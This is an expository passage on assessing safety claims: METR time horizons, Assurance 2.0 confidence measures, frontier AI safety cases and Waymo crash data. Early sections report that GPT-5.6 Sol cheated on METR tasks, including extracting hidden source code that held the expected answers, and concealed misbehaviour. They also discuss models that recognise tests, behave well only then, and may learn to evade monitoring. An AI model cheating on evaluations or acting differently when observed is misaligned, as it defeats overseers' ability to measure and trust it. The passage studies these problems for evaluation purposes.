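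The 50 percent horizon describes a model's ability rather than its reliability. If the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + t/h), where h is the horizon. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 2.8 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

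| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were already few. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Wide intervals also have other causes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

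METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is cautious when the claim is that an agent dependably does honest work, but optimistic when the claim is that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because a model that can break into its own test has shown a skill that might matter elsewhere. An assessor who cannot decide how to count cheating should report the range of estimates. GPT-5.6 Sol's range is too wide to support a claim that depends on its time horizon.

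METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may be sound, but some of the evidence for it came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

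Critics dispute what the horizon measures even when models don't cheat. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences between the benchmark tasks and real work that METR's researchers had already listed. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. An agent that sometimes makes an irreversible error could therefore score well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than the benchmark suggests.

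METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The scoring result is also a reason to be careful with model graders when the answers are matters of judgement.

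### Models that recognise a test

Capability tests do not show how a model will use its abilities. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research, but in its summary it does not try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties, such as reliably following its developers' intentions. Testing for such properties is harder because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

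Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well on them, but otherwise misbehaves at a rate f, as it does in real use. The tests then measure

measured rate = (1 − r) · f

If 3,000 independent tests find no misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour under test is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But a model may behave well in the tests it recognises and misbehave elsewhere. If it recognised 90 percent of the tests, only the other 300 limit how often it misbehaves when it does not recognise a test, and that limit is 1 percent. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no limit on that rate. Usually nobody knows what fraction of the tests the model recognised, and running more tests of the same kind does not help to estimate it. Bayesian confidence in the model's safety also levels off as clean results accumulate, because they cannot rule out an unsafe model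 that recognises every test. The same can happen when test results might be perfectly correlated.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, and that reliable testing before release has become harder. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the BrowseComp benchmark by itself. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

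METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. METR wrote that it might be more worried by a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, in Salako and Zhao's model, one isolated failure can raise confidence by showing that the tests can reveal failures.

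The reassurance is limited, however. METR suggests that OpenAI would also have detected more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power, but obvious misbehaviour is the easiest kind to detect. METR also says that normal testing before release cannot establish whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Testers with that access could check the monitors as they would any test oracle, by planting examples of concealed misbehaviour among the records of real use, but the result would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour they planted.

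## Judging confidence in the whole argument

A reviewer could accept all thirty-four supporting items in SMIRK's safety case and still doubt its conclusion. A necessary claim may be missing, a result may support a slightly different claim from the one it is cited for, or many small doubts may add up to a large one.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed a stricter way to build and review assurance arguments. A reviewer using their method checks that each step follows logically, weighs the evidence, looks for reasons to doubt the argument, and decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

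### Making each step follow

In many assurance cases the supporting claims make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, which means that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. They usually achieve this by adding a side-claim, a condition that must be true for the step to hold. If engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete.

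Suppose SMIRK's developers had claimed that the car never hits a pedestrian inside its ODD because it starts to brake as soon as a collision is imminent. That inference depends on the side-claim that a car which brakes at that moment always stops in time. Two of the 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian contradict it. Writing down a side-claim turns a gap in the reasoning into a statement that someone has to support, though it doesn't make anything more certain by itself.

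Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. They illustrate the difference with a problem that the US Army Air Force took to its statisticians during the Second World War. Aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts were accurate, but they didn't show that the fuselage needed more armour, because they came only from aircraft that had survived. Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, since aircraft with badly damaged engines had not come back.

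### Weighing the evidence

High confidence in a claim is not always due to the evidence offered for it. Someone who was 98 percent sure before a test and is 98 percent sure afterwards has learned nothing from it. Confirmation measures therefore assess how much difference the evidence makes. One of them comes from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking:

weight of evidence = log₁₀ [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

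Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing E if C is false. The ratio is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim.

Suppose the claim is that a test oracle never overlooks a failure, and the only alternative is that it overlooks a fifth of them. Testers give it 20 outputs known to be wrong, and it flags all 20. A perfect oracle would always do this, while the poor one would do so with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115. The weight is log₁₀(1/0.0115), or 1.94, and the odds rise by a factor of about 87. An assessor who started at even odds would now be 98.9 percent sure. But if the alternative were an oracle that overlooks one failure in 100, that oracle would pass the same check 82 percent of the time, and the weight would be only 0.09.

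Evidence can also look strong but have zero weight. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, developers have thoroughly checked their oracle against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. The oracle would have passed that check whether or not it judges the changed requirements correctly, so the two probabilities are equal and the weight is zero.

Another measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the confidence after the evidence divided by the confidence before it. The two can disagree:

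| Confidence before and after | Keynes's measure | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the value of 0.26 rather lukewarm, and expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. The second row is an exception that matters for safety. Raising confidence from 90 to 99 percent removes nine-tenths of the doubt, yet Keynes's measure is almost zero. That increase took 26,600 failure-free demands in the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). Good's measure suits claims that an assessor already believes but needs to believe more firmly.

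The same reasoning helps a reviewer decide what to ask for next. A reviewer who is 99 percent sure that another batch of tests will pass gains little from seeing it pass, because the result can raise confidence in any claim by a factor of at most 1/0.99. A different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code without running it, is more likely to give a surprising result.

Most of these probabilities are expert judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on them, and think that even the labels "low", "medium" and "high" can expose weak evidence. Testers can measure some of them, though, for example by checking whether an oracle detects known errors.

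### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the case. The two simulated collisions are a rebutting defeater, because they are evidence that a claim is false. The claim about the oracle has an undercutting defeater, because the oracle was checked against an old version. The claim may be true, but that evidence does not support it.

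Looking for defeaters can improve a claim as well as refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a test report stating that a system passed N tests. A reviewer asks whether an unreliable system could have produced the same report. It could, because almost any system eventually passes N tests if nobody counts the failures. The developers then have to claim more precisely that the system handled N successive demands without failure and that no other failures occurred.

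While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it challenges is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The developers can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Before accepting it, they have to judge how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. They also have to consider residual doubts together, because a few dozen minor warnings from a code-analysis tool may be tolerable even if several hundred are not.

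The search ends when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can check directly that a case meets this demanding standard, because the most important doubts are the ones nobody has thought of.

Engineers also disagree about how much credit a resolved defeater deserves. Some think resolving it only restores the confidence they had before anyone raised it, while others think it should add some. Good's measure suggests that a favourable result is evidence for the claim when the investigation could easily have gone against it, but not when the developers would have dismissed the doubt whatever they found. One published method simply counts resolved defeaters, which gives a trivial doubt the same importance as a fatal one.

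### One number for the whole case

A verdict of sound or unsound does not tell a manager whether more testing is worth the money. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that expressing confidence in words can mislead too. Planners of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But numbers did not help before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Managers relied on risk estimates that left out much of what they did not know, while their engineers had serious doubts about the seals.

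Suppose a top claim needs twenty supporting claims, and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the reviewer knows nothing about how they depend on one another, the only guarantee comes from adding up the doubts:

1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0

This floor applies if the doubts never overlap, so that exactly one claim is always false. At the other extreme, all the doubts have a single cause, such as a possible mistake in the specification. The twenty claims are then either all true or all false, and the probability that they are all true is 95 percent. With the same twenty judgements, the probability that every claim is true can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. To guarantee 95 percent for the whole set, the reviewer would have to be 99.75 percent sure of each claim.

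These figures are lower limits on confidence in the top claim, because a system can be safe even if its safety case contains a false claim. Thorough work also lowers them, because a developer who replaces one vague claim with five careful ones adds five chances to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby once used both calculations and no longer recommend either for general use.

In the newer method, the calculation depends on the claims' purpose. If several kinds of evidence address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise as the reviewer combines them. If each claim covers a different part of the subject, the reviewer takes a weighted average. The reviewer then multiplies the result by the confidence in any side-claim.

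The average confidence can hide a weak claim. If nineteen claims are at 99 percent and one is at 60 percent, the average is about 97 percent. But if the top claim is true only when all twenty are, its probability is at most 60 percent. The average is easier to defend as the share of the reviewer's concerns that the claims remove than as the probability that the top claim is true.

### Graydon and Holloway's examination

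In a 2017 paper, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in an argument. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, which link uncertain statements through conditional probabilities. Another five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, which separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to worked examples published by the methods' inventors and found that every method could produce an implausible result.

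One example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers eliminated hazards A and B, with a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their own calculation to the same inputs.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Bayesian network | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
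| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

A reviewer using the network would be 86 percent sure that the system was safe even if almost certain that the developers had overlooked a hazard.

Graydon and Holloway also showed that some results depend on how an author divides the argument. Two claims held with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still held with 95 percent confidence, the average rises to 90.9 percent with no new evidence.

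Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after a reviewer has accepted the logic, and that no reviewer would accept a side-claim held at 0.01 percent. They call the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. That is right for test results but less convincing for expert opinions, since an expert may well give 95 percent to the whole and to every part. The logical check also does not settle what to do with the claim held at 60 percent, which one reviewer might accept and another reject. Bloomfield and Rushby hope the calculation will draw attention to such claims, but the average will not reveal them, so a reviewer has to look at the separate figures.

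A more basic objection is that the inventors of these methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases (Graydon and Holloway, cited in Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*). Even a method that avoids the known counterexamples still needs such a test. Researchers would have to score many old assurance cases and check whether the claims scored at 90 percent were true about nine times in ten.

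Until someone does that, the calculations are most useful for comparing two versions of an argument or finding where more evidence would help most. When a decision needs a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise stating it in the claim itself, for example "the pfd is below 10⁻³". The developers then have to support that number with a statistical argument whose assumptions a reviewer can check, which is a better basis for a decision than a score calculated from the structure of the case.

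### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often gained confidence by reviewing the case, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the probabilities.

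The interviewees also mentioned the extra work, poor guidance and the difficulty of interpreting the results. Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the figure of 13 out of 19 cannot be generalised to the whole industry. The study records what people trust, which may differ from what works. For example, peer review is popular, but an assessor cannot infer from this how many flaws reviewers miss.

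### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published templates, including one for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot give attackers significant help. This kind of argument fails once the model gains the relevant ability. The developer then has to argue that safeguards control the model, or that it can be trusted not to misuse its abilities.

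Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of that template. They studied a claim that the developer could take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within the next five, and they would switch the model off within one more day. Each of these claims had a side-claim, and a further side-claim was that there would be no delay between the three stages.

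For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed confidence of 60, 90 and 80 percent in the evidence for the three stages, and added figures for the four side-claims. Multiplying all seven gave 20 percent, and adding up the doubts gave a floor of zero. To reach 95 percent, each of the seven would have to be about 99.3 percent certain, and the seven were only a small part of a full case. They write that both calculations assume independence, but only the multiplication does. The floor holds however the claims are related, which matters here because the same staff and budget might support all three stages.

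The fragment and the template contain a mixture of measurements and judgements:

| Claim | What a developer can measure | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives attackers no significant help | Its scores on security tasks | Whether the tasks resemble what real attackers would do |
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day | Detection times for known attacks | How many attacks nobody has detected |
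| Staff switch the model off within a day | Times in practice drills | Whether executives would accept the cost in a real emergency |
| A new kind of attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days | Damage from past attacks | Whether AI-enabled attacks will be similar |

The record of detected attacks leaves out the undetected ones, which matter most. The judgement about executives may be the hardest to support, because a successful drill costs the company very little.

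Barrett and colleagues tried to make such judgements repeatable by asking a panel of language models. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, gave them expert roles such as economist or policy analyst, and let them revise their estimates for up to five rounds after seeing a summary of the others' answers. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, they report that the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on the website Metaculus. They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the template, and it rated seven of them between 62 and 73 percent likely to hold, including the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, at 67 percent.

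Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but fifty copies of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Good calibration is also not enough, because a forecaster who gave every question the average rate of "yes" answers would be well calibrated but could not tell a serious defeater from a minor one. Barrett and colleagues concluded that putting a number on confidence was difficult, though the attempt could improve the case. They also noted that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for sufficient weight of evidence.

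Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. In established industries, engineers start a safety case early in design and maintain it until they retire the system. In their reading, most frontier AI safety cases are made after training and rest on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as only one part of the argument. For a language model, the case might record how the developer changed the training to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous weapons. They warn that a document written only to support a release can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company has already decided.

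Their critique is itself a judgement, since it compares published proposals with established practice and does not measure whether that practice makes systems safer. The National Research Council found little evidence on that question. There is still a good reason to want records from development: if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, evidence about how it was trained may reveal something that the test results cannot.

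Established practice may not transfer completely either. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot derive a full list of hazards from a specification. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the supplier has changed it without notice. Evaluators often argue that a model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody certified those. In each case, a deductive argument would need a side-claim that is hard to support, for instance that testing has found every dangerous ability.

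### Independent review and reproducible evidence

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. This encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Barrett and colleagues give the example of developers who test a model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it.

They recommend that the team first look for defeaters itself, then ask colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally bring in outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. A participant attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest that a separate team write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

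Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. That works only if both sides can see the evidence, and METR depended partly on OpenAI for its evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reviewers can also estimate how many defeaters they have missed, using the calculation testers use for overlooked pedestrians. Suppose two reviewers work separately and find 30 and 24 defeaters, with 18 on both lists, for a total of 36 different defeaters. If they miss defeaters independently, there are about 30 × 24/18, or 40, so about four are still unfound. As with the pedestrians, the true number is probably higher.

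Independent checks of the underlying research appear to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examines ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making capable systems behave in ways compatible with human values. Navaie reports that none of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent interval for the share with independent verification runs from zero to 27.8 percent. Navaie was also the only assessor. A larger study with a second assessor is under way.

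A reviewer can ask developers for the exact model version, the prompts, the raw outputs and the grading code, so that another team can repeat the measurement. Repeating it can expose mistakes in how the developers ran or scored the test, but cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

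## Checking the claim against operation

Real use can reveal flaws in a test that repeating the test would not, because the safety claim is about failures in real use. Developers therefore need to learn from operation while exposing as few people as possible to a system that may be less safe than they thought.

### Releasing a system in stages

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes one way to check a claim against operation for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had by then made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. That is too few to justify confidence in a fleet's whole lifetime, but a regulator can ask for confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and then use the record from those months to justify confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

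Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini later worked out the mathematics of the approach for automated vehicles and called it "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it as using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to set a lower limit on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. That limit tightens as safe operation accumulates.

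A simple case shows how such a calculation works. Suppose an assessor can defend a probability θ that the system has no fault of the relevant kind, but cannot say how large the probability of failure on demand (pfd), x, would be if it had one. After n demands without failure, the chance of completing m more without failure is at least the lowest value, over all x, of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

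The worst x is a moderate one. A much less reliable system would probably have failed already, and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next stage. When failures are rare, the result depends only on θ and on the length of the next stage relative to the record so far:

| Next stage compared with the record | Chance of no failure, θ = 90% | Chance of no failure, θ = 99% |
|---|---|---|
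| One tenth as long | at least 99.6% | at least 99.96% |
| Equally long | at least 97.4% | at least 99.7% |
| Ten times as long | at least 92.7% | at least 99.3% |
| 100 times as long | at least 90.5% | at least 99.1% |

If each mile counts as a demand, a company with a million clean miles and a θ of 90 percent has at least a 97.4 percent chance of a clean second million. If it doubles its total mileage at every stage, the worst-case risk of a failure in each stage stays at 2.6 percent. If it instead adds a million miles at a time, that risk falls to 0.4 percent once the company has ten million clean miles. Expanding slowly lets the company stop after the first failure, while few cars are on the road, though it doesn't make the cars safer.

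The calculation relies on the same conditions as failure-free testing, which are less likely to hold during expansion because companies often grow by entering new cities. The belief that a learned component has no faults is also hard to defend. An assessor who can defend only a failure rate of at most ε must multiply the limit by (1 − ε)ᵐ. Even for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, the chance of at least one fatal failure in the next billion miles would be about 10 percent.

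### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crashes and compares them with those of human drivers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rate as exact.

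| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected, and in 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, where there were 88 compared with 169 expected. The counts include crashes that the other driver caused.

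The comparison depends as much on the human benchmark as on Waymo's own count. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo uses local police data and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark leaves out freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles are both in the total. In 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles, so counting crashes instead would lower the national human rate by about 44%.

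People also fail to report many crashes, while Waymo must report even minor ones. US regulators estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. If it divides the rate by 0.68, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent without the adjustment, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes involving airbag deployment or serious injury, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

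The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so being safer than average does not mean being safer than a sober driver in a new car. On vehicle age, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

### An independent comparison

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless and human crash rates for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). To correct for under-reporting of human crashes, they removed driverless crashes that a person would probably not have reported to the police, rather than raising the human count. This left 22 percent of 736 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

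Waymo's cars were in 64 of these crashes while driving about 50 million miles without a human driver, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the interval for this reduction is about 59 to 75 percent. The interval does not account for mistakes in judging which crashes people would have reported, for example when someone complained of pain but left the scene.

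The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4 percent higher. For injury crashes alone, the overall reduction was 81 percent, very close to Waymo's figure. The agreement is useful because the two groups handled under-reporting differently. But the data are less independent than the analysis, because IIHS also used Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

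### Deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. That distance is close to the 275 million miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate.

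Waymo's most serious category contains three crashes, of which anywhere from zero to three may have been fatal. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is roughly the national death rate if none was fatal, and about 2.6 times that rate if all three were. This comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. The count of three could also rise, since Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time.

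The large reduction in injuries suggests that deaths will fall too, but the size of the fall depends on the mix of crashes, and Waymo's mix differs from that of human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes but only about 17 percent of those expected from human drivers. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crash that people have, so they cannot reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

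### Which miles count after a change

Waymo's totals combine data from every software release since its driverless service began. They measure the effect of the service as a whole, but an assessor deciding whether to approve the next release needs to know how much of that data applies to it.

Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to this problem. The assessor is confident to degree θ that the old version met its engineering goal ε, and to degree φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven a miles without a death and the new one b miles. The worst-case confidence that the new version's death rate is at most p is G/(G + H + J), where

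G = (φ + θ − 1) · (1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

H = (1 − θ) · (1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

J = (1 − φ) · (1 − f)ᵃ · (1 − p)ᵇ

and f is the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. G represents the case where both versions meet the goal, and H the case where both are just worse than the limit. In J the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the limit. Old miles reduce H, but they barely affect J, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same clean record.

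With a θ of 90 percent and a goal 100 times better than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death were enough to show at 95 percent confidence that the old version was as safe as human drivers. To make the same claim for the new version, the assessor needs:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

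Only an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can add the old miles to the new ones. A doubt of 1 percent adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With a φ of 80 percent, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor seems to know more than before. This happens because the assessor held a 90 percent belief that the old version met a strict goal, but has only a weaker, indirect belief about the new one. An assessor who can defend the stronger belief directly for the new version should use it.

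Old miles alone can never raise confidence above (φ + θ − 1)/θ, which is about 78 percent for a φ of 80 percent and 98.9 percent for a φ of 99 percent. With the higher φ, about 93 million old miles would be enough to approve the new version without any new driving. Beyond about 14 billion clean miles, however, confidence would fall back below 95 percent, because so long a record makes it more likely that the old version is almost perfect, and the small doubt that the new one is worse then carries more weight.

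The same formula applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which adverse scenarios fall from 14 percent of driving in the old setting to 9 percent in the new one, and uses this to motivate a φ of 90 percent. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4 percent with no earlier record and 89.9 percent with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting, and more old scenarios would add little.

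The evidence for φ is the weak point. A smaller share of adverse scenarios suggests there will be fewer failures, but it does not establish a probability of 90 percent, and the new setting may contain hazards the old one lacked. For a retrained network, comparing the old and new versions on the same recordings supports φ only for conditions like those in the recordings.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

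Operation provides useful evidence only if the records contain enough detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that checks an automated car's plans and allows each one or intervenes. It raises a false alarm when it intervenes needlessly and commits a miss when it allows a dangerous plan. Their hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two misses, and the rest are correct.

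Compiling such a log takes work because, if the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking before calling the braking a false alarm. A company might save money by recording only that four decisions were wrong.

Let P be the probability of a false alarm and Q the probability of a miss. The probability of the full record is proportional to P²Q²(1 − P − Q)⁴⁹⁹⁹⁶. The probability of the record that counts only total errors is proportional to (P + Q)⁴(1 − P − Q)⁴⁹⁹⁹⁶, which depends only on the total error rate, P + Q.

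To see the effect, suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure beforehand that the total error rate is at most 10⁻⁴ and wants to claim that it is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor can also defend a floor, either 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the total or 10⁻⁶ for each kind of error. Salako and Muhammad's theorems then give these worst-case confidences:

| What the log contains | Floor on the total only | Floor on each kind of error |
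|---|---|---|
| Four errors of unknown type | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Two false alarms and two misses | 0% | 99.3% |
| Four misses | 0% | 6.6% |

If the assessor sets a floor only on the total, every good monitor might still make just one kind of error. A good monitor could then never produce a log with both kinds, and one that makes only false alarms could never produce a log with four misses. Confidence drops to zero in both cases. A separate floor for each kind of error prevents this, but a good monitor might still miss very rarely, so four misses lower confidence sharply.

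The log without error types gives 99.3 percent confidence in every case. The assessor's method guarantees the most cautious answer only for the evidence that went into it. If the types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the errors among the types and reporting the lowest. Here that would be 6.6 percent or zero, so finding out what kind of errors occurred could be far more useful than another month of driving.

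The problem appears only after a failure, because all the calculations agree until then. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a monitor makes its first error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. If the assessor knows the type and has separate floors, restoring 95 percent confidence takes about 10¹³ more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as when the type is unknown.

The model assumes that decisions are independent and that the log labels every one correctly. It treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad and does not convert the error rate into an accident rate. A company that counts false alarms and misses separately can at least do that conversion later.

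### Updating confidence while the system runs

Crash statistics take months to accumulate, and an operator may want an earlier warning. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) attach monitors to individual claims in a safety case and adjust confidence in those claims as the system runs.

Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, the three values are r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2). Herd, Heinemann and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. They then added uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

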